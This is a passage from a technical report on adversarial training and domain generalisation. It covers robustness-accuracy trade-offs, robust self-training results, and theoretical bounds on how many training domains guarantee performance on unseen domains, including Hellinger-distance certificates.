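which is an increase whenever $\lambda_2>3\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=10$, it rises from 1 to 2.75. In general, write $v$ for the part of the true weights that the extra examples reveal, $w$ for the part that remains unknown, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the inputs. The extra examples lower the error by

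$$v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term is never negative, but the second can be negative and larger in magnitude. The harm disappears when the examples together determine every weight, because $w$ is then zero.

### Whether more data removes the cost

The theory above assumes outputs without noise. Mehrabi and colleagues study what happens with unlimited but noisy data. For linear regression against an adversary who can choose any distribution in a $W_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the worst-case risk is

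$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(y-x^\top\theta)^2]}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\Big)^2.$$

Suppose that $y=x+\text{noise}$, where $x$ has variance 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, the best weight on $x$ against the adversary is about 0.84 instead of 1, which raises the clean squared error from 0.25 to 0.275. More data does not remove this difference. Without noise, the best weight is 1 for every $\varepsilon$ below 1, so the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy disappears. It also disappears in one of their classification problems, which has two normally distributed classes and $\ell_2$ perturbations.

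More data can even raise clean error. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, analyse a similar classification problem with a linear loss. Extra data lowered clean error when the adversary was weak but raised it almost from the start when the adversary was strong. The follow-up to Raghunathan and colleagues' paper points out that such strong perturbations can change the correct label, which small changes to a photograph don't do. More data is therefore a plausible fix only when perturbations are small.

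Labels are expensive, so the follow-up uses unlabelled images in a procedure called robust self-training:

1. Train a network by ERM on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled ones.
3. Train a second network on both sets, with a clean loss and an attacked loss on each.

For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this provably gives a clean error no higher than that of the first model, and an error under attack equal to the clean error. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 500,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 itself came from, and a radius of 8/255:

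| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| AT with PGD | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training recovered more than half of the clean accuracy that adversarial training had lost, and it also made the network more robust. But ordinary self-training is the fair baseline, because it used the same extra images. It was still 4.6 points more accurate than robust self-training on clean images.

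Other remedies change the training itself. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) finds that the gradients of the clean and attacked losses conflict more as the radius grows, which is consistent with small radii working well on corrupted images. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) examines penalties that pull together a network's features for a clean image and its perturbed copy. It attributes the conflict to the clean features moving towards the perturbed ones, which adds noise, whereas movement in the other direction removes it.

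*ExGrad* (2026) subtracts some of the clean gradient from each update instead of giving the clean loss more weight. This improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and also improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. An update may still lower the clean loss after the subtraction, because the adversarial gradient can point partly in the same direction as the clean gradient.

### Constraining the clean risk of adversarial training

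Sener and Koltun's idea carries over to AT if the attacked loss takes the place of the domain penalty. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, had already proposed a problem of this form:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta;x,y)]\le\rho.$$

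The user sets the level $\rho$ of clean risk they will accept, so the constraint is softer than Sener and Koltun's. Unlike the mixed loss with a fixed $\lambda$, the constraint limits clean risk directly. Their algorithm also samples perturbations with a high loss instead of searching only for the worst one. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with it reached over 85% clean accuracy and over 50% accuracy under attack. They called this a significant improvement on earlier methods, but the clean accuracy is still well below ERM's.

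These tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with no unseen domains. Sener and Koltun tested their solver only with penalties designed for domain generalisation. We can therefore only infer how a constraint would affect AT on a new domain.

A limit on training error alone would probably do little. The CIFAR-10 network of Raghunathan and colleagues classified every clean training image correctly, yet its clean test accuracy fell by eight points, so such a limit would not have prevented the drop. The limit would have to apply to held-out images from the training domains, or the learner would need extra unlabelled images from those domains.

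If such a limit fully restored ERM's accuracy on the training domains and the gap stayed as Alhamoud and colleagues measured it, the mixed loss would still score 0.8 to 3.1 points below ERM on all four targets. TRADES would beat ERM only on VLCS, by 0.6 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

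## What a handful of training domains can guarantee

Low risk on the training domains limits the risk on a new domain only if some assumption connects them. The usual assumption in learning theory is that all domains, including the target, are drawn at random from one population, such as all the hospitals in a country. The number of training domains then acts as a sample size, just as the number of images does within one domain.

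If a model, fixed in advance, makes no errors at three randomly drawn hospitals, we still can't rule out at 95% confidence that it fails at up to 63% of all hospitals, however many scans each one provides. Even if it failed completely at 63% of hospitals, three random draws would miss all of those with probability $0.37^3$, or about 5%. Lowering that 63% to 5% takes perfect results at 59 hospitals. For many benchmarks, even the assumption of random sampling is hard to justify, since nobody drew photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches at random from a population of styles.

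### Two sample sizes in one bound

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, bound the excess risk of ERM in this setting. Let $\mathcal E$ be the population of domains, and let $R_{\mathcal E}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal E}[R_P(\theta)]$ be a model's average risk over it. The learner gets $n$ domains with $m$ examples each, so $mn$ examples in total. For a loss between 0 and 1, the ERM model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

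$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\mathcal E}(\hat\theta)]-\min_\theta R_{\mathcal E}(\theta)\ \le\ 2\,\mathcal R_{mn}+2\,\mathcal R_n,\qquad \mathcal R_n=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_\theta\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\sigma_jR_{P_j}(\theta)\Big].$$

Each $\sigma_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. $\mathcal R_n$ is a Rademacher complexity, which measures how strongly the models' risks can correlate with random signs, and $\mathcal R_{mn}$ is the same quantity for the losses on individual examples. For typical model classes, the first term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{mn}$ and the second like $1/\sqrt n$. Adding photographs from the same three domains therefore lowers only the first term.

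The domain term, $2\mathcal R_n$, can be very large for a flexible class of networks. Suppose every network's error rate on each training domain lies between 5% and 65%, and that for any subset of these domains, some network has 65% error on each domain in the subset and 5% on each of the others. Then $2\mathcal R_n$ equals the difference, 60 percentage points.

This bound concerns the average over all possible draws of the training data. The paper's first version, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, has one that holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$ and adds two terms for sampling error:

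$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and three training domains, the last term is $2\sqrt{\ln(40)/6}=1.57$. The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous even without the complexity terms. Reducing the last term to 0.1 would take about 740 domains. Because the failure probability is $2\delta$, these figures give only 90% confidence, and reaching 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 880 domains.

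Few collections have that many. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, counted the domains in two benchmark suites. The last column below gives the sampling term for $\delta=0.05$:

| Collection | Domains | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita | 4 each, 3 for training | 1.57 |
| CivilComments | 16 | 0.68 |
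| FMoW (satellite images) | 80 | 0.30 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 323 | 0.15 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 120,084 | 0.008 |

(Except in the first row, the term assumes that every domain is available for training.)

The revised version by Gouk and colleagues also has a high-confidence bound on risk, whose sampling term now shrinks with $mn$ instead of $n$ alone. That bound is wrong because its proof treats images from one domain as independent draws from the population, which they are not. One counterexample is a class with a single model that is always right on half of the population's domains and always wrong on the other half. Its average risk is 0.5, and both complexity terms are zero. With three domains and unlimited images, the bound would make it nearly certain that the model's average error on those three is at least 50%. But half of the time the model fails on at most one of the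 three, so its error is below 50%.

$R_{\mathcal E}$ is also an average over domains, which is little comfort to the one hospital where a model fails. Li and colleagues use a form of Chebyshev's inequality to cover single domains. With probability at least $1-\kappa$, a new domain $P$ has

$$R_P(\theta)\le R_{\mathcal E}(\theta)+\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{Var}_{P'\sim\mathcal E}[R_{P'}(\theta)]}.$$

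If a model's error rate averages 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points between domains, its error on a new domain will be below 32% with at least 95% probability. Three domains give only a rough idea of that standard deviation.

The bound is useful in practice because it suggests that the best model for a new domain is simpler than the best model for a familiar one. Li and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on fixed features from a pre-trained network, and the best regularisation for new domains was always stronger than the best for familiar ones. Choosing its strength on a held-out training domain, instead of on held-out images from all the training domains, raised accuracy from 38.8% to 45.4% on TerraIncognita and from 70.6% to 74.3% on PACS, but made no real difference on VLCS. AT might benefit from the same procedure, because a held-out domain could reveal a helpful perturbation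 radius that validation on clean images from the training domains would rule out.

### Lower limits that apply to every algorithm

A better algorithm can't remove the dependence on $n$ without further assumptions. Gouk and colleagues prove this with an extreme population in which every domain consists of one image, repeated. For example, suppose there are six such domains, all equally likely, and the model class can label the six images in every possible way. Three randomly drawn domains reveal at most three labels, however many copies of each image the learner gets. If the labels are coin flips, any learner errs half of the time on the images it hasn't seen, so its average error across all six is at least 25%, although some model in the class labels them all correctly.

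Wang, Wu and Zhang state a more general limit. Let $V$ be the VC dimension of the model class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. Assume unlimited data from each of $n\ge V$ training domains, and $k\le V$ possible inputs. In this report's notation (theirs uses $E$ for the number of domains and $n$ for the examples in each), the worst-case excess risk of the best possible algorithm is at least

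$$c\,\min\left\{\frac{k-1}{nh},\ \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}\right\},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $h$, between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the domains agree on labels. The proof has four steps:

1. Give each input except the last a hidden correct label.
2. Let each domain copy each hidden label with probability $(1+h)/2$ and flip it otherwise.
3. Show that a learner with low excess risk must recover most of the hidden labels.
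4. Show that two sets of hidden labels that differ in one place produce such similar data that telling them apart takes many domains.

The last step contains an error. When $h=1$, no domain flips a label, so one fully observed domain reveals every label and the excess risk should be zero, but the bound is still positive. The calculation treats each domain as if it showed the label of one random input, which contradicts the assumption of unlimited data from domains that contain all the inputs. The stated rate holds if each domain contains a single input, as in Gouk and colleagues' construction.

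The proof's constant is 1/54, so for a class with $V=k=1{,}000$ and a small $h$, an excess risk of one percentage point would require at least 3,400 domains. The theorem does not directly cover cases with fewer domains than $V$, which include every large network on PACS, but having fewer domains can't make the worst case easier.

These limits apply to any method that learns from training data, including AT. Perturbing training images doesn't show how to label images from an unseen domain. Gouk and colleagues conclude that no method can substantially outperform ERM, meaning that ERM's worst-case risk shrinks at the best possible rate. That limit concerns the worst case, so AT could still do better or worse than ERM on a particular problem, such as classifying sketches.

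Wang, Wu and Zhang also trained nine algorithms on coloured digits with up to 192 domains. They tested on digits whose colour was unrelated to the label, where label noise limits accuracy to 75%. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with four domains to 72.3% with ten, 73.3% with thirty and 74.4% with 192. With 192 domains, group DRO also scored 74.4% and invariant risk minimisation scored 72.9%.

The design makes extra domains unusually helpful. Each training domain had its own link between colour and label, drawn uniformly between perfect disagreement and perfect agreement. Pooling many such domains cancels out the links, so ERM learns to ignore colour. If colour had agreed with the label in 80% to 95% of images in every domain, it would have remained a predictive shortcut even with a thousand domains. The total number of training images also rose with the number of domains.

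### Low error on nearly every domain

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) aims to keep the error below a threshold $\tau$ on all but a small fraction of new domains, which is a stricter goal than a low average error. Pooled ERM can fail at this. In the paper's example, one model has 30% error on every domain, and another has no error on half of the domains and 50% error on the other half. ERM picks the second because its average error is only 25%, despite its much higher error on half of the domains. The paper instead minimises the highest error on any training domain, as group DRO does with domains as the groups.

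The number of domains needed depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. Call a set of domains shattered if, however one divides it in two, some model has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every domain in one part and above $\tau$ on every domain in the other. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest shattered set. If some model has an error somewhat below $\tau-\alpha$ everywhere, and the errors on the training domains are known accurately, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fraction of new domains with an error above $\tau$ is at most a constant times

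$$\frac{d\log^2n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

A nearly matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm can guarantee a failing fraction below $d/(16n)$, though this bound uses a slightly stricter threshold and may add a few domains to the family. So with three training domains, no algorithm can guarantee that at most a tenth of new domains fail if $d$ is 5 or more. A flexible network class can probably shatter any handful of distinct drawing styles.

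The dimension is at most of order $V\log(1/\alpha)$ and can be far smaller. It is at most 1 if the domains are so similar that no reasonably good model's error changes much between them. But it is generally hard to compute, and it depends on domains that nobody has sampled. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) analyses a related problem in which a classifier returns a set of labels and a domain counts as a success if performance on it reaches a chosen level. There too, the learner needs enough domains and enough examples in each.

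Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, assume no population of domains and let an adversary choose every domain. No absolute guarantee is possible then, because the training domains could all be identical and the target completely different. They instead require the learner to do about as well on the target as the worst model in a benchmark set, which contains every model with an error of at most $\beta$ on each training domain.

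Suppose many networks err on at most 5% of photographs, paintings and cartoons, but on sketches some err on 10% and others on 60%. The guarantee is then only that the error on sketches is at most 60%, because the training data alone give no reason to prefer one of these networks. An argument for AT needs such a reason, for instance evidence that target images resemble small perturbations of the training images. AT must also keep its clean error within $\beta$ to stay in the benchmark set, which it often fails to do at large perturbation radii.

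If some model has an error of at most $\alpha$ on all $k$ training domains, the total number of labelled examples needed is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\,\big(V+\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

Allowing benchmark models to fail on a fraction $\gamma$ of the training domains replaces $k$ with $1/\gamma$. For $\alpha=0.02$, $\beta=0.05$, $V=1{,}000$ and 300 domains, the formula gives about 17 million examples without this relaxation and about 5.6 million with $\gamma=0.01$. The relaxed benchmark set is larger, so its worst member may do worse on the target. When domains are drawn at random, the relaxation reduces only the number of labelled examples needed, and the number of domains must still grow with the shattering dimension. Labelled examples from the target don't lower the worst-case requirement until there are roughly enough of them to learn from the target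 alone.

### Assuming that the domains are close

Other guarantees need few domains because they limit how far the target can be from the training data. The classic one, from Ben-David and colleagues, compares a source domain $S$ with a target $T$. As Wang and colleagues give it in their survey, for every model in the class,

$$R_T(\theta)\le R_S(\theta)+d(S,T)+\lambda.$$

Two models in the class may disagree at different rates on the source and target domains. The divergence $d(S,T)$ is the largest such difference over all pairs of models. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target risk that any single model achieves. With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 0.10 and $\lambda=0.04$, the target error is at most 19%.

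Before deployment, one would need unlabelled target images to estimate the divergence and labelled ones to estimate $\lambda$. Domain generalisation provides neither. Even with unlabelled images, the sampling term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2N)+\log(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

for $N$ images from each domain. With $V=1{,}000$ and 50,000 images it is 2.7, and lowering it to 0.1 would take about 60 million images per domain. As with Zou and Liu's discrepancy, a flexible class of networks may also push the divergence between photographs and sketches close to its maximum of 1.

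Gouk and colleagues prove a version for a whole population. If no model's risk can differ by more than $\sigma$ between two domains, the excess risk of ERM is at most $2\mathcal R_{mn}+\sigma$, with no separate term for the number of domains. We can measure $\sigma$ when, for example, the domains mix the same components in different proportions. If hospitals differ only in their share of older patients, which ranges from 40% to 60%, then $\sigma$ is at most 0.2, and admission records are enough to check this.

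A class of models that are all invariant to a certain transformation also has a small $\sigma$ for domains related by that transformation. But every model in the class must be invariant, and the choice of class can't depend on the training data. AT doesn't meet these conditions, because it finds one model that is stable on the training images within a class that contains many unstable ones.

Gouk and colleagues also consider domains in which the same images occur with different frequencies. If no image is more than $\rho$ times as common in one domain as in another, the excess risk of ERM is at most $2\rho\,\mathcal R_{mn}$ plus $\rho-1$ times the training error. With $\rho=2$ and a training error of 3%, the second term is 3 percentage points. Under this condition, data from a single domain can be enough. The condition fails for photographs and sketches, since a sketch never occurs among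 photographs.

### Assuming that stable features stay stable

Haotian Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, put the assumption on features instead of whole domains. The variation $\mathcal V(\phi)$ of a feature $\phi$ is the largest distance between its distributions in two domains, among inputs with the same label. An expansion function $s$ limits how much this can grow outside the training domains:

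$$\mathcal V_{\text{all}}(\phi)\le s\big(\mathcal V_{\text{train}}(\phi)\big)\quad\text{for every sufficiently informative feature }\phi.$$

The function $s$ never decreases, satisfies $s(x)\ge x$, and approaches 0 as $x$ does. As $s(\mathcal V_{\text{train}})$ shrinks, so does the bound on the gap between the worst risk over all domains and the worst risk over the training domains. The variation must also be small for combinations of features, because two features can each keep the same distribution while the relationship between them changes.

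Suppose that 90% of cows stand on grass in one training domain, 80% in another and 10% in the target. In total variation distance, the background varies by 0.1 across the training domains and by 0.8 overall, so $s(0.1)$ must be at least 0.8. The cow's shape doesn't vary, either in training or overall. Here the theory gives a useful guarantee only for models whose features hardly vary in training.

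A developer can estimate the training variation from labelled data, at least for simple features. The expansion function depends on the unseen domains, so no amount of training data can establish it. With only the training domains, a developer can at most refute a proposed $s$, by holding out one domain and finding a feature whose variation increases more than $s$ allows when that domain is added back.

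### Mixtures of the training domains and beyond

Three training domains are enough to bound a model's risk on any mixture of them because, as with mixes of groups, the risk on the mixture can't exceed the highest risk on any one domain. Suppose a model errs on 5%, 7% and 9% of held-out images from three domains, with 2,000 images from each. Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.2 percentage points to cover all three at 95% confidence, so the error on any mixture is at most 12.2%. This holds for any model and any way of training it. However, nobody can check whether the target is a mixture of the training domains without target data, and some targets certainly aren't, such as sketches when the training domains are photographs and paintings.

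Extrapolation allows negative weights. For example, the reversed domain of Colored MNIST is 8 times the domain where colour agrees with the label for 80% of digits minus 7 times the domain where it agrees for 90%. A model that uses only colour misclassifies 20% of digits in the first training domain and 10% in the second, so it misclassifies $8\times20\%-7\times10\%=90\%$ in the reversed domain. The calculation is exact when the training risks are known, but an uncertainty of one point in each can become 15 points in the risk on the reversed domain.

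Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed both cases in 2021, for an adversary who keeps presenting new combinations of domains. According to Gouk and colleagues, Rosenfeld's team found that ERM is minimax optimal in this setting, meaning no method has a better worst case.

### Certificates for a shift of stated size

Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the risk of a finished model without looking inside it. They measure the shift from $P$ to $Q$ by the Hellinger distance, $H(P,Q)^2=1-\int\sqrt{dP\,dQ}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. When the loss counts errors and the error rate on $P$ is $p$, the highest possible error rate at distance $\rho$ is

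$$\sin^2\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt p+\arccos(1-\rho^2)\big),$$

as long as the two angles add up to at most 90 degrees. For a model with 5% error, the limit is 12.9% at a distance of 0.1 and 36.9% at 0.3. Beyond 0.88 the certificate is vacuous.

The difficulty is knowing $\rho$, because estimating a Hellinger distance between two sets of photographs is infeasible in practice, even with target images. The distance is easy to calculate when only known proportions change. In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of birds match their background. The distance from there to an even split is 0.39, and for an ERM model with 2.7% error, the certificate limits error on the even split to 44%. If only the proportions change, simple arithmetic gives a lower limit. At worst, all the errors fall on the 5% of birds with the wrong background, which means 54% error on those birds and 27% on the even split. The certificate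 is looser because it also allows for changes within each group.

Hellinger certificates and the $W_\infty$ ball behind AT cover almost opposite kinds of shift. Slightly altering one pixel in every image stays well inside the ball but can raise the Hellinger distance to 1. The change from 50% to 60% cows has a Hellinger distance of only 0.07, but no $W_\infty$ ball covers it.
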